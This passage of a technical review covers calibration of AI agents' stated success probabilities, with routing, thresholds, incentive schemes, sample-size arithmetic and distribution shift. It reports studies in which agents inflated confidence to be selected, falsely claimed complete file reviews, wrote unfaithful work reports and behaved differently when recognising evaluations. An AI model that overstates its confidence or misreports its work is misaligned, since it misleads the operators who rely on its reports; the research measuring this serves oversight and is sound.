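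The result for gpt-oss on biology is more surprising, since its AUROC was well above 0.5. But a pooled AUROC compares answers to different questions, while a router has to choose between answers to the same question. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained a predictor for the mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.81, yet it picked a correct answer 49.9% of the time, almost the same as raw confidence. Its most useful input was the discussion round number, which is the same for all the agents competing for a turn.

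The mathematics result for gpt-oss is also weak evidence about mixed populations, because the pool held three copies of one model, run with settings that suppress random variation. Only about 1,184 of the 11,122 choices included both a correct and an incorrect answer, and a perfect router would have reached only 54.9% accuracy.

In 20% of cases in this setting, the agent that won the turn gave a different answer in its public message than it had given privately, so the confidence it had stated to win the turn applied to an answer it had dropped. Most of the new answers had not appeared earlier in the discussion.

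### When the most confident agent is the right one

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, derive when picking one agent beats averaging all of them. They measure each forecast by its Brier loss, summed over the possible answers. For any weighted average of the agents' forecasts,

loss of the average = average loss of the agents − diversity,

where diversity is the agents' average squared distance from the averaged forecast. Picking a single agent gives up the diversity term. It therefore pays only if the chosen agent's loss is lower than the average agent's by more than the diversity.

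Suppose five agents each specialise in a different fifth of a set of questions with four options. An agent puts 90% on the correct answer within its speciality and 25% on every option elsewhere. By their formula, a router has the lower loss if it finds the specialist more than 32% of the time, against 20% by chance. With two agents and two specialities, it must find the specialist more than 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. These conditions favour routing, because agents without the relevant knowledge give every option the same probability.

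A confident specialist can also correct a shared mistake. Suppose four agents put 60% on the same wrong answer and 10% on the correct one, while the fifth puts 90% on the correct one. Averaging their forecasts favors the wrong answer, 49% to 26%, but picking the most confident agent gives the correct one.

In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, all the agents had equally good readings of the same fact, so the majority was more reliable and the lone confident agent was nearly always wrong. In this example, one agent knows something the others don't. The stated probabilities can look much the same in both cases, so an operator needs a record of which agents succeed on which kinds of task.

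Agents may defer to more confident agents even without a router. When Bause and colleagues had five agents discuss multiple-choice questions, the agents usually reached a consensus, and an agent's confidence relative to the others strongly predicted its influence.

Routing also has to beat always using the best single model. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) counts the questions that the best model gets wrong and the router gets right, then subtracts those that the best model gets right and the router gets wrong. Confidence was positively correlated with correctness, but the routers gained little, probably because confidence was informative mostly on questions the best model already answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, routing between two models lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points and took 4.7 times as long.

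Correcting each model's estimated probabilities separately can improve the choice, because it changes how the models compare. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages. Predictors estimated the chance of success for each of eight model configurations, using the model's internal activations before it answered. A router then chose the configuration with the highest estimate, with an optional deduction for cost.

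Predictors trained only on English still ranked problems fairly well in other languages, but their probabilities no longer matched the success rates. The router succeeded on 80.8% of the test problems. Applying Platt scaling separately to each configuration raised this to 85.0%, although it didn't change any configuration's ranking of the problems. Training on all ten languages, with the same total number of examples, reached 86.6%.

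Always using the strongest configuration would have succeeded 85.9% of the time. The best router did 0.7 points better, which is within the margin of error, but it cut the estimated cost by 13%. Once costs were counted, recalibration alone closed about a quarter of the gap between the English and multilingual routers. Better discrimination explained at least part of the rest.

### Passing a probability to the next agent

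An agent can also use another agent's stated probability to decide how far to trust its work. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents to work this way. The first agent answers part of a question and passes on its answer, its evidence and a probability that the answer is correct. The second decides whether to rely on that answer or search again. Fan and colleagues trained the first agent for both accuracy and calibration, then froze it and trained the second on its actual reports.

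On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the pair with a probability in the handoff answered 59.0% correctly. A pair trained for accuracy alone, with no probability in the handoff, answered 47.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% for a single trained agent. Splitting the work without a measure of reliability therefore lowered accuracy, since the first agent's mistakes can mislead the second when they aren't marked as unreliable.

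The second agent did use the first agent's stated probability. It searched more often when that probability was low, and accuracy fell to 50.0% when the experimenters hid the probability and to 49.3% when they replaced it with a random one. In a different arrangement, where the second agent reviewed a complete mathematical solution, hiding the probability lowered accuracy by only about one point, while replacing it with a random one lowered accuracy by almost six. The second agent could judge the solution by reading it, but a random probability sometimes misled it.

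Exchanging badly calibrated probabilities can make answers less accurate than exchanging none. In a third arrangement, the second agent combined two reports. It answered 61.5% of questions correctly with the full training, but 51.8% without the part that directly fits its own probabilities to outcomes. Agents that exchanged no probabilities answered 54.8% correctly. All the agents started from the same eight-billion-parameter model, and each second agent learned from one particular partner. If an operator replaced the first agent, the second might misinterpret a stated probability of 0.8 from the replacement.

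### One threshold for every agent

Instead of choosing between agents, an operator may accept any result whose stated probability is high enough. Even when the agents are calibrated, a common threshold can let through very different shares of their failures. Suppose two calibrated agents handle 600 tasks each and state only 0.9 or 0.3. The first states 0.9 on 500 tasks and the second on 100. If the operator accepts results at 0.5 or above, it accepts 50 of the first agent's 120 failures and 10 of the second's 360.

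| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 80% | 40% |
| Accepted results | 500 | 100 |
| Failures among accepted results | 50 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| All failures | 120 | 360 |
| Share of failures accepted | 42% | 3% |
| Share of successes rejected | 6% | 63% |

Accepted results from the two agents are equally reliable, but the first agent's failures are 15 times as likely to be accepted as the second's, and the second agent's successes are 10 times as likely to be rejected as the first's. Such a gap can also occur when agents use more than two numbers. In the two-group example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, where scores are continuous, a threshold of 0.50 lets through 26.7% of one group's negative cases and 9.3% of the other's.

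Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general theorem behind such differences. They considered three conditions, which for agents are:

- each agent is calibrated;
- the average statement on failed tasks is the same for both agents;
- the average statement on successful tasks is the same for both agents.

All three conditions can hold only if the agents have equal base rates or predict every outcome perfectly. This follows from the identity given earlier for calibrated agents, b × (1 − x) = (1 − b) × y, where b is the base rate, x the average stated probability on successes and y the average stated probability on failures. Two agents with different values of b can share x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the conditions nearly hold, the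 agents must have nearly equal base rates or predict almost perfectly.

The theorem came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both were correct, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally well calibrated for both will usually give them different rates of false alarms.

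Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are not in themselves a fault. If a correct result is worth V, a failed one costs C and a rejected one is worth nothing, accepting pays whenever

stated probability ≥ C / (V + C).

This formula doesn't include the agent's identity. If V and C are the same for every agent and the stated probabilities are good estimates, using one threshold for all agents gives the best decision on each task. The first agent has more accepted failures because more of its tasks have stated probabilities above the threshold.

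Forcing the agents' acceptance rates to match would lose value. With V = C = 1, an accepted result at 0.9 is worth 0.8 on average. The operator would have to reject about 467 of the first agent's 500 results at 0.9 to lower its rate from 42% to the second agent's 3%, which would lose about 373 units of value. Raising the second agent's rate to 42% would mean accepting 200 of its results at 0.3, which would lose 80 units.

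This argument is convincing for agents, which have no obvious claim to equal error rates, but it assumes that their failures do equal harm. If one agent drafts emails and the other issues refunds, they need different thresholds. The argument also assumes that a given stated probability corresponds to the same success rate for each agent. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from Broward County, Florida, where fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A single threshold on those scores would detain some women while releasing riskier men.

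The agents must also discriminate. If the first agent said 0.8 on every task, the operator would accept all 120 of its failures.

### Agents that choose their own work

An agent can apply a threshold to its own stated probability of success when it decides whether to take a job. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for short coding tasks. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The tasks were selected so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn about nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn about $0.50 per contract offered.

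The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted contracts with negative expected profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after seeing its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose.

Sonnet became more cautious about accepting contracts, though it still overestimated its chances and did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve. Its estimates were somewhat informative, so declining the contracts it was least sure of was enough to make money.

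A companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, separates overconfidence from poor discrimination by using a fixed rule to decide which contracts to accept. When the rule used GPT-4.1's estimates unadjusted, the model accepted every contract and earned nothing. With the threshold that best fitted its actual record, it earned about $0.10 per contract. Removing the overconfidence gained a fifth of what perfect self-knowledge would, and the rest would have to come from better discrimination. When the models could solve nearly all or very few of the tasks, even the best threshold did no better than chance.

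### Paying agents to be chosen

So far the agents have had no reason to misstate their chances of success. But if agents are rewarded for being chosen, the easiest way to get the reward is to state a higher probability. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of six language-model agents, from which the system selected the two most confident. Each agent first gave an ordinary estimate, then gave a new one after learning how it would be rewarded.

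When the reward depended only on selection, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 compared with a neutral request to restate it. Of those that could move from below the cutoff to above it, 96% did. Adding a reward based on the Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 52% still crossed the cutoff. These agents were responding to rewards described in a prompt. Whether a deployed agent behaves the same way will depend on what its training rewarded.

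A strictly proper score makes honest reporting an agent's best strategy only when the score is its whole payoff. Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 0.60 but must state 0.70 to be chosen. Overstating by d raises its expected Brier penalty by d², here 0.01. If being chosen is worth 0.05, the agent gains by overstating, and it would gain from any required overstatement below √0.05, or about 0.22. A heavier Brier penalty narrows this range but never eliminates it, because a small enough overstatement adds less penalty than being chosen is worth.

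One remedy is to pay every agent according to whether the task succeeds, whoever does it. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) gives an example with two agents, each of which receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. If the better agent does the task and has an 80% chance of success, each agent expects 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. If the other agent has a 70% chance and lied to get the job, it would cut its own expected payment to 0.10. But this only encourages the agents to get their order right, because the better agent could say 0.99 instead of 0.80 and lose nothing.

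Another remedy is to deduct the value of being chosen from the winner's payment, so that only the Brier score influences the statement. Zhou and colleagues tested this and a combined scheme that also makes each agent bear the effect of its statement on the others. A tool showed the agents the expected payoff of each possible statement. On average, their statements differed from their original estimates by 0.325 with an uncompensated Brier payment, 0.007 with the deduction alone, and 0.014 with the combined scheme. The share of agents crossing the cutoff fell from 75% to 2.1% with the deduction alone and 0.8% with the combined scheme.

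Both schemes require the operator to know how much each agent values being chosen and to have outcomes for agents that were not chosen. Zhou and colleagues propose checking a random sample of all the agents' work and scaling up the payments, so that an operator who checks one result in ten pays ten times the score on it. This keeps the average incentive the same but makes individual payments much more variable. If agents state their chances of success before starting, the operator must also let some unchosen agents do the task.

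*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that an operator who can't change the payments can raise the approval threshold instead. Suppose the operator wants to approve agents whose true chance of success is at least 0.6, and approval is worth 0.04 to an agent on the Brier score scale. An agent will then overstate its chance by up to √0.04 = 0.2 to gain approval. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.8, agents that believe their chance is 0.6 or more will state at least 0.8, while those below 0.6 won't, because overstating by that much would lose them more than approval is worth.

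The decisions are then as good as if every agent had been honest, but the stated probabilities are no longer calibrated. Every agent with a true chance of success between 0.6 and 0.8 states 0.8. If those chances are evenly spread, about 70% of these agents' tasks succeed. The method fails when approval is worth more than 0.16, because an agent with a true chance just below 0.6 would then gain by stating 1.0, and the bar cannot be set above 1.0.

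Choosing a threshold is also harder in a mixed population, because the right threshold depends on how much each agent values approval. An agent that values approval at 0.09 would overstate its probability of success by up to 0.3, so it could pass the threshold of 0.8 when its true probability is only 0.5.

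## How many held-out outcomes does a calibration check need?

Measuring an agent's success rate at one stated probability to within 8 percentage points takes about 100 graded tasks. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,540. In a mixed population, each agent needs that many tasks in each range of stated probability, so few operators can collect enough outcomes for precise checks everywhere. Small samples can also give a calibrated agent a large ECE or let a badly calibrated agent pass a significance test.

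### The steps of a check

1. Fix each agent's model, tools and instructions, along with any recalibration map, and decide which tasks to use and how many.
2. Have each agent state its chance of success, and store the statement before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Grade each result without showing the grader what the agent stated.
4. Sort each agent's tasks into ranges of stated probability, and compare the average statement in each range with the success rate.

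The number of tasks belongs in the first step because someone who keeps adding tasks until an agent passes may be waiting for a lucky run.

A calibration check should test the stated probabilities that people will act on. When a router chooses the most confident agent for each task, for example, these are the probabilities stated by the agents it chooses.

### Separate tasks for fitting and testing

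A recalibration map usually looks better on the tasks used to fit it than on new ones. Isotonic regression is the extreme case, because its ECE on the fitting data is zero for any agent. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% on tasks where it says 0.8, but by luck it completes 43 of the 50 such tasks in the fitting data. The map will turn 0.8 into 0.86, which matches those 50 tasks but is 6 percentage points too high for new ones.

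The simplest remedy is to fit the map on some of the tasks and test it on the rest. If the predictor also learns from outcomes, it needs a third set, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends. The drawback of splitting is that each outcome serves only one purpose.

Cross-fitting uses the outcomes more fully. Khan and Misri divide their questions into five parts, fit the map on four and apply it to the fifth, then repeat until they have left out each part once. Every question then has a corrected probability from a map fitted without it, so the test can include all the questions.

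*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compared three ways to use 200 labelled cases in a two-stage correction. Using the same cases for both stages gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.33, presumably because the first stage's flexible decision trees fitted those cases so closely that the second stage had little error left to learn from. Splitting the cases in half reduced the ECE to 0.096, and five-part cross-fitting reduced it to 0.076.

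All attempts at one task must stay on the same side of the split. Suppose an agent says 0.8 on an impossible task and fails it five times. If three of the failures go into the fitting set, the map lowers 0.8 partly because of them, and the two failures in the test set seem to confirm the correction, even though all five are evidence about a single task. The same problem arises when several agents attempt the same task. Khan and Misri also held out a whole set of questions, because questions from one source can resemble each other even when no question appears twice.

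A split by task shows how well a correction works for known agents on new tasks. Testing whether it works for a new agent requires holding out all of an agent's records. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) tried both kinds of split when correcting automatic judgements of whether agents had succeeded. The correction still lowered the Brier score in all eight tests when one agent was left out at a time. However, those tests covered only four agents, so they are weak evidence that it would work for another.

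### Margins for one agent and for twenty

If an agent succeeds at rate r on n independent tasks, the standard error of the observed rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. At a rate of 80% with 100 outcomes,

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078,

or about 8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many outcomes.

| True success rate | Margin with 100 outcomes | Margin with 400 outcomes | Outcomes for a 2-point margin |
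|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8 points | 4.9 points | 2,401 |
| 80% | 7.8 points | 3.9 points | 1,537 |
| 95% | 4.3 points | 2.1 points | 457 |

The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If an agent states a 0.99 chance of success on each of 100 tasks and completes them all, the formula gives a margin of zero. But an agent that fails 3% of the time would complete all 100 about once in 20 tries. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 tasks without a single failure.

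Suppose an operator has 20 agents and wants to check five ranges of stated probability for each. With 100 outcomes per range, that takes 20 × 5 × 100 = 10,000 graded tasks, assuming the agents use all five ranges equally often. If an agent's stated probabilities fall in one range only 5% of the time, it needs about 2,000 tasks to produce 100 outcomes in that range. Partial pooling can improve the estimates for small groups.

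With 100 comparisons, about five will fall outside their 95% margins even if every agent is perfectly calibrated. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. In this example, it widens the margin at an 80% success rate from 8 points to 14. Restoring the 8-point margin would take about 315 outcomes per range, or 31,500 in all.

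These figures also assume that outcomes are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the usual standard error with one adjusted for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjusted error was three times as large, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Agent tasks that share a codebase or a customer could cause the same problem.

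Repeating a task adds less information than attempting a new one. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. With K attempts at each task, the variance of the average falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one attempt. Running 100 tasks five times each is then as precise as running 214 tasks once, but requires grading 500 attempts. By the same formula, the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues ran five times each were about as informative as 56 tasks run once.

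### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated agent

Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent states probabilities very close to 50% on 100 tasks, and the checker sorts them into ten bins of ten. By chance, some bins will have four successes and others seven. The ECE averages the absolute gaps between each bin's success rate and 50%, so gaps above and below 50% don't cancel. The agent's ECE is therefore about 0.12 on average, even though its true calibration error is zero.

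The expected ECE depends heavily on how the tasks are binned. It is 0.04 with all 100 tasks in one bin, but 0.50 with each task in its own bin, because every outcome is either 0 or 1 and so differs from the stated probability by 0.5.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew, and found it most severe for perfectly calibrated models. More data helps only if each bin receives more outcomes. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, proved that if the bins keep narrowing so that the number of outcomes in each stays limited, the expected error never falls to zero, however large the sample.

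In a mixed population, this bias can look like agents' errors cancelling. Suppose 20 perfectly calibrated agents, who all state probabilities near 50%, have 100 outcomes each. With ten equal bins, each agent's ECE is about 0.12, but the pooled ECE is about 0.03 because each bin then holds 200 outcomes instead of 10. A low pooled ECE with high per-agent ECEs is therefore evidence that agents err in opposite directions only if the difference is larger than chance would produce.

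A checker can use simulation to estimate how large an ECE a calibrated agent would get by chance. The checker keeps the agent's stated probabilities but replaces each real outcome with a random one, drawn using the stated probability of success. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of ECEs to expect from a calibrated agent with the same statements and bins. In the example with ten bins of ten, about 95% of the simulated ECEs would be below 0.18, so an observed ECE of 0.15 would be unremarkable, while 0.25 would be strong evidence of miscalibration. Lane describes a more general version, called consistency resampling.

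Another remedy is to subtract the part of the error that chance is expected to cause. This is easiest with squared gaps. If bin b has n_b outcomes, a success rate of f_b and a mean stated probability of p_b, the corrected value for the bin is

(f_b − p_b)² − f_b(1 − f_b)/(n_b − 1).

In the example, the squared gap and the subtracted term both average 0.025, so the corrected error averages zero. It can be negative in a particular sample when the observed gaps are smaller than chance would usually produce.

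Roelofs and colleagues also found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less bias than bins of equal width. Their own method starts with a few such bins and adds more as long as the success rate keeps rising from each bin to the next. On ten image classifiers, it identified the best of three recalibration methods seven times, compared with three times for the usual ECE. A biased measure can therefore lead an operator to choose the wrong recalibration method.

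### Plots without bins

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins. They sort the cases by stated probability and plot a running total of outcome minus stated probability, divided by the total number of cases. The line stays roughly flat where the agent is calibrated, falls where it is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. If an agent says 0.5 on 50 tasks and completes 25, then says 0.9 on another 50 and completes 35, its line is at zero after the first 50 tasks and falls to −0.10 by the end.

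The Kuiper metric requires no bins and summarizes the plot as its highest point minus its lowest. This equals the largest total error over any continuous range of stated probabilities, so overconfidence in one range can't cancel out underconfidence in another. For a calibrated agent with statements near 50%, the metric's expected value keeps shrinking as outcomes accumulate, from about 0.08 with 100 to about 0.008 with 10,000.

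*Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (Tygert, 2024) uses the same kind of plot to compare part of a population with the whole. For agents, one would subtract the pool's success rate at similar stated probabilities instead of the stated probability. For agents A and B, which both always say 0.7, A's line would rise steadily and B's would fall.

### When outcomes are scarce

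A full calibration curve is very unstable in small samples. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 checks, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether covid patients will deteriorate. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the resulting curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

With so few outcomes, it is better to estimate two numbers than a whole curve. One can fit Platt scaling in its log-odds form and use the slope a and intercept b to measure the calibration error rather than correct it. For a calibrated agent, a is 1 and b is 0. According to the medical article *Calibration*, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. An error at a single stated probability may not show up in either number.

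Even estimating the slope takes a lot of data. For the covid model, Riley and colleagues calculated that 949 patients would give a 95% interval for the slope 0.3 wide, from 0.85 to 1.15 if the model was calibrated. With 100 patients the interval would be about 0.9 wide, so a true slope of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.6. Comparing the average prediction with the overall event rate required only 423 patients for the precision they wanted. An operator with 100 outcomes per agent should start with that comparison.

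### Passing a test is not proof of calibration

The usual significance test checks whether the outcomes would be unlikely for a calibrated agent. If they wouldn't, the agent may be calibrated, or the sample may be too small to tell. Suppose an agent states a success probability of 0.8 on each of 20 tasks, but its true success rate is 70%. A standard 5% test would reject calibration only if the agent completed 11 or fewer tasks, or all 20, so the agent would pass about 89% of the time.

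With a large sample, by contrast, a test can reject calibration over an error that hardly matters. If the true rate were 79%, for example, a test with 100,000 outcomes would almost certainly reject calibration.

*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems by reversing the test. The checker states a tolerance, then assumes the agent's error exceeds it until the outcomes show otherwise. In practice, the agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies within the tolerance of its stated probability. A 90% interval keeps the chance of wrongly passing an agent to about 5%, because an agent outside the tolerance errs in only one direction.

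With a tolerance of 5 points at a stated 0.8, the interval must lie between 75% and 85%. After 100 outcomes, even an agent with exactly 80 successes would not pass, because its interval would run from about 73% to 87%. A perfectly calibrated agent needs about 550 outcomes to have an 80% chance of passing. If only overconfidence matters, the check can drop the upper limit, and about 400 outcomes are enough.

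Valentin also uses tolerances, but in tests that assume the forecaster is within tolerance and reject that assumption only on strong evidence. This prevents a forecaster from failing over trivial errors when the sample is large, but a small sample still makes passing easier. A test meant to show that an agent is safe to rely on should instead assume that the agent is outside tolerance until strong evidence shows otherwise, so that an agent with too little data does not pass.

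Testing the whole curve this way takes even more data. Dimitriadis and colleagues construct a band that contains the entire calibration curve with a chosen level of confidence, assuming only that success rates never fall as stated probabilities rise. The band needs at least 5,000 outcomes to be usefully narrow. For 20 agents, that would be at least 100,000 graded tasks, so most operators should test only the few stated probabilities their decisions depend on.

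### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Testing on more tasks doesn't remove grading errors. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct results and 10% of failed ones. An agent that says 0.95 and succeeds 95% of the time will have a recorded success rate of 91%, so it will look overconfident. If the agent says 0.2 and succeeds 20% of the time, the recorded rate will be 27%, so it will look underconfident.

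If the grader's error rates are known, one can reverse the effect:

true rate = (recorded rate − share of failures accepted) / (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted).

For a recorded rate of 78%, this gives (0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.80. *SALUS* (2026) applies this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, to an automatic auditor of database-query benchmarks, using 200 hand-labelled tasks to estimate the auditor's error rates. It found errors in about 37% of one benchmark's tasks, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%. Hand-labelling a sample makes automatic grading usable but adds uncertainty.

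The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same errors for every agent. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that 23 solved attempts by one type of agent on τ-bench's airline tasks were recorded as failures because the agent's conversations ended without triggering the grader. An operator should therefore hand-check some results from each agent.

Hand-checking isn't always easy either. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had two language models independently judge 150 attempts, separating real failures from grading errors and broken tasks. The models disagreed on the verdict or its category in 74 cases, all of which went to human reviewers.

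### Why agents shouldn't grade themselves

The easiest way to collect outcomes is to ask the agent whether it succeeded, but then the same mistaken belief can lead the agent both to state a high probability of success and to report a success that didn't happen.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* to compare agents' reports with their actions. They asked agents running on 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Tool-use records showed which files each agent had opened. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

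In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the final report explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the untouched files. The combined share ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file.

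The OverclaimBench results show how far self-grading could distort a calibration check, although the agents didn't state probabilities. If a checker counted every run as complete unless the agent admitted a gap, the recorded success rate would be 87%, while the true rate was 32%. Agents that gave themselves an 87% chance of covering every file would look perfectly calibrated but would be overconfident by 55 points.

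These rates come from five scenarios designed to make thorough review demanding, so they shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. The benchmark also measures whether agents did the work they reported, not whether the work was correct.

Evidence from real use is mixed, partly because researchers count different things. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. Some of those claims were about details of work that may have succeeded. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted only severe misrepresentations of success and found them in about 2% of 8,600 sessions.

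An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built or improved other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. With only 21 such reports, their true error rate could still be as high as 13%, but an operator who can check only some reports should start with claimed successes.

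## Does a calibration check still hold once agents are deployed?

A calibration check made before deployment still holds if live tasks resemble the held-out ones in every way that affects success. No number of ungraded live tasks is enough to confirm this, but grading a random sample of live tasks can. Even 16 graded tasks of a new kind can be more useful than a correction carried over from old kinds of tasks.

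### Held-out sets and live samples

To check calibration, an operator can collect a held-out set of tasks before deployment or grade a random sample of live tasks afterwards. The held-out set gives a result before anyone relies on the agent, graders can prepare good answer keys for it, and the operator can reuse it for the next agent. But it contains only the tasks that people expected, as they were at the time of collection.

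A live sample contains the tasks that people actually send. If an agent handles 2,000 tasks a week and the operator randomly selects 5% of them for grading, those 100 tasks give the same margin of error as 100 held-out ones. However, the results come only after people have acted on the agent's stated probabilities, and the graders usually have no answer key. A live sample also becomes outdated as tasks and tools change.

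Models often recognise tests, as Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, so the probabilities an agent states on test tasks may not represent those it states on live ones. There is some evidence that behaviour differs too. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made safe decisions less often in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its rate of safe decisions substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. The agents stated no probabilities, so the size of any effect on calibration is unknown.

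### Three kinds of shift

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of distribution shift for medical models, all of which can also affect agents.

Under covariate shift, the mix of tasks changes but each task keeps the same chance of success. The coding agent from earlier says 0.9 for every small bug fix and every database migration, but completes 90% of the fixes and 40% of the migrations. On a held-out set of 30 fixes and 20 migrations, it succeeds 70% of the time. If live tasks are one-fifth fixes and four-fifths migrations, its success rate falls to 50%, even though it is no worse at either kind of task. An agent that said 0.9 for fixes and 0.4 for migrations would stay calibrated under any mix of the two.

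In label shift, the base rate of success changes, but successes still look like earlier successes and failures like earlier failures. Suppose an agent repairs failing software tests. It succeeds if the fault is in the project's own code and fails if the fault is in an outside service. When the outside service has more faults than usual for a month, the agent fails at more of its tasks, but each kind of fault produces the same error messages as before. The agent's stated probabilities of success are then too high because they still reflect the old base rate.

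In concept shift, the relation between the task and its outcome changes. For example, when an airline redesigns its website, an agent's booking tool may start pressing the wrong button. The requests look the same and the agent still states a 0.8 probability of success, but fewer bookings go through.

A provider can cause the same problem by updating a model without changing its name. The updated model is a new agent by the definition used here, but the operator may not know it has changed. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 the same radiology questions again after several months, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

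Real shifts often change both how common an outcome is and how it relates to the predictors, and AUROC can stay stable when this happens. In one study that the review covers, seven models that predicted acute kidney injury ranked patients about as well at the end of nine years as at the start, but their calibration drifted because both kinds of change had occurred.

### Reweighting old outcomes

If the shift is purely covariate shift, an operator can correct for it without grading any live tasks. The method, importance weighting, counts each held-out outcome more or less heavily, depending on how common that kind of task is in live use:

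w(x) = share of live tasks of kind x / share of held-out tasks of kind x.

For the coding agent, fixes make up 60% of the held-out set and 20% of live tasks, so each fix has a weight of 1/3. Migrations make up 40% and 80%, so each has a weight of 2. The weighted success rate at 0.9 is

(27 × 1/3 + 8 × 2) / 50 = 25 / 50 = 50%,

which matches the live rate. The same weights work for the Brier score or any other average loss, so the operator can also fit a recalibration map to the weighted outcomes.

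Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is 2,500 / 83.3 = 30, so the 50 weighted outcomes are about as informative as 30 equally weighted ones.

Live tasks rarely fall into two neat kinds, so in practice the weights come from a classifier trained to tell live tasks from held-out ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, a task's weight is c / (1 − c), where c is the classifier's estimated probability that the task is live.

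In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) give two conditions for exact weights to recover the live loss. Each task must have the same chance of success as before, and every kind of live task must also occur in the held-out data, because no weight can make up for a missing kind.

### Adjusting the base rate

Under label shift, the remedy is to replace the old base rate with the new one. If the operator knows the new rate, the log-odds formula given earlier makes the correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker showed in 2002 how to estimate the new rate from ungraded cases. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes their procedure, which for agents runs as follows:

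1. Start with the base rate from the held-out set.
2. Correct every live statement to the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the corrected statements and take the result as the new estimate.
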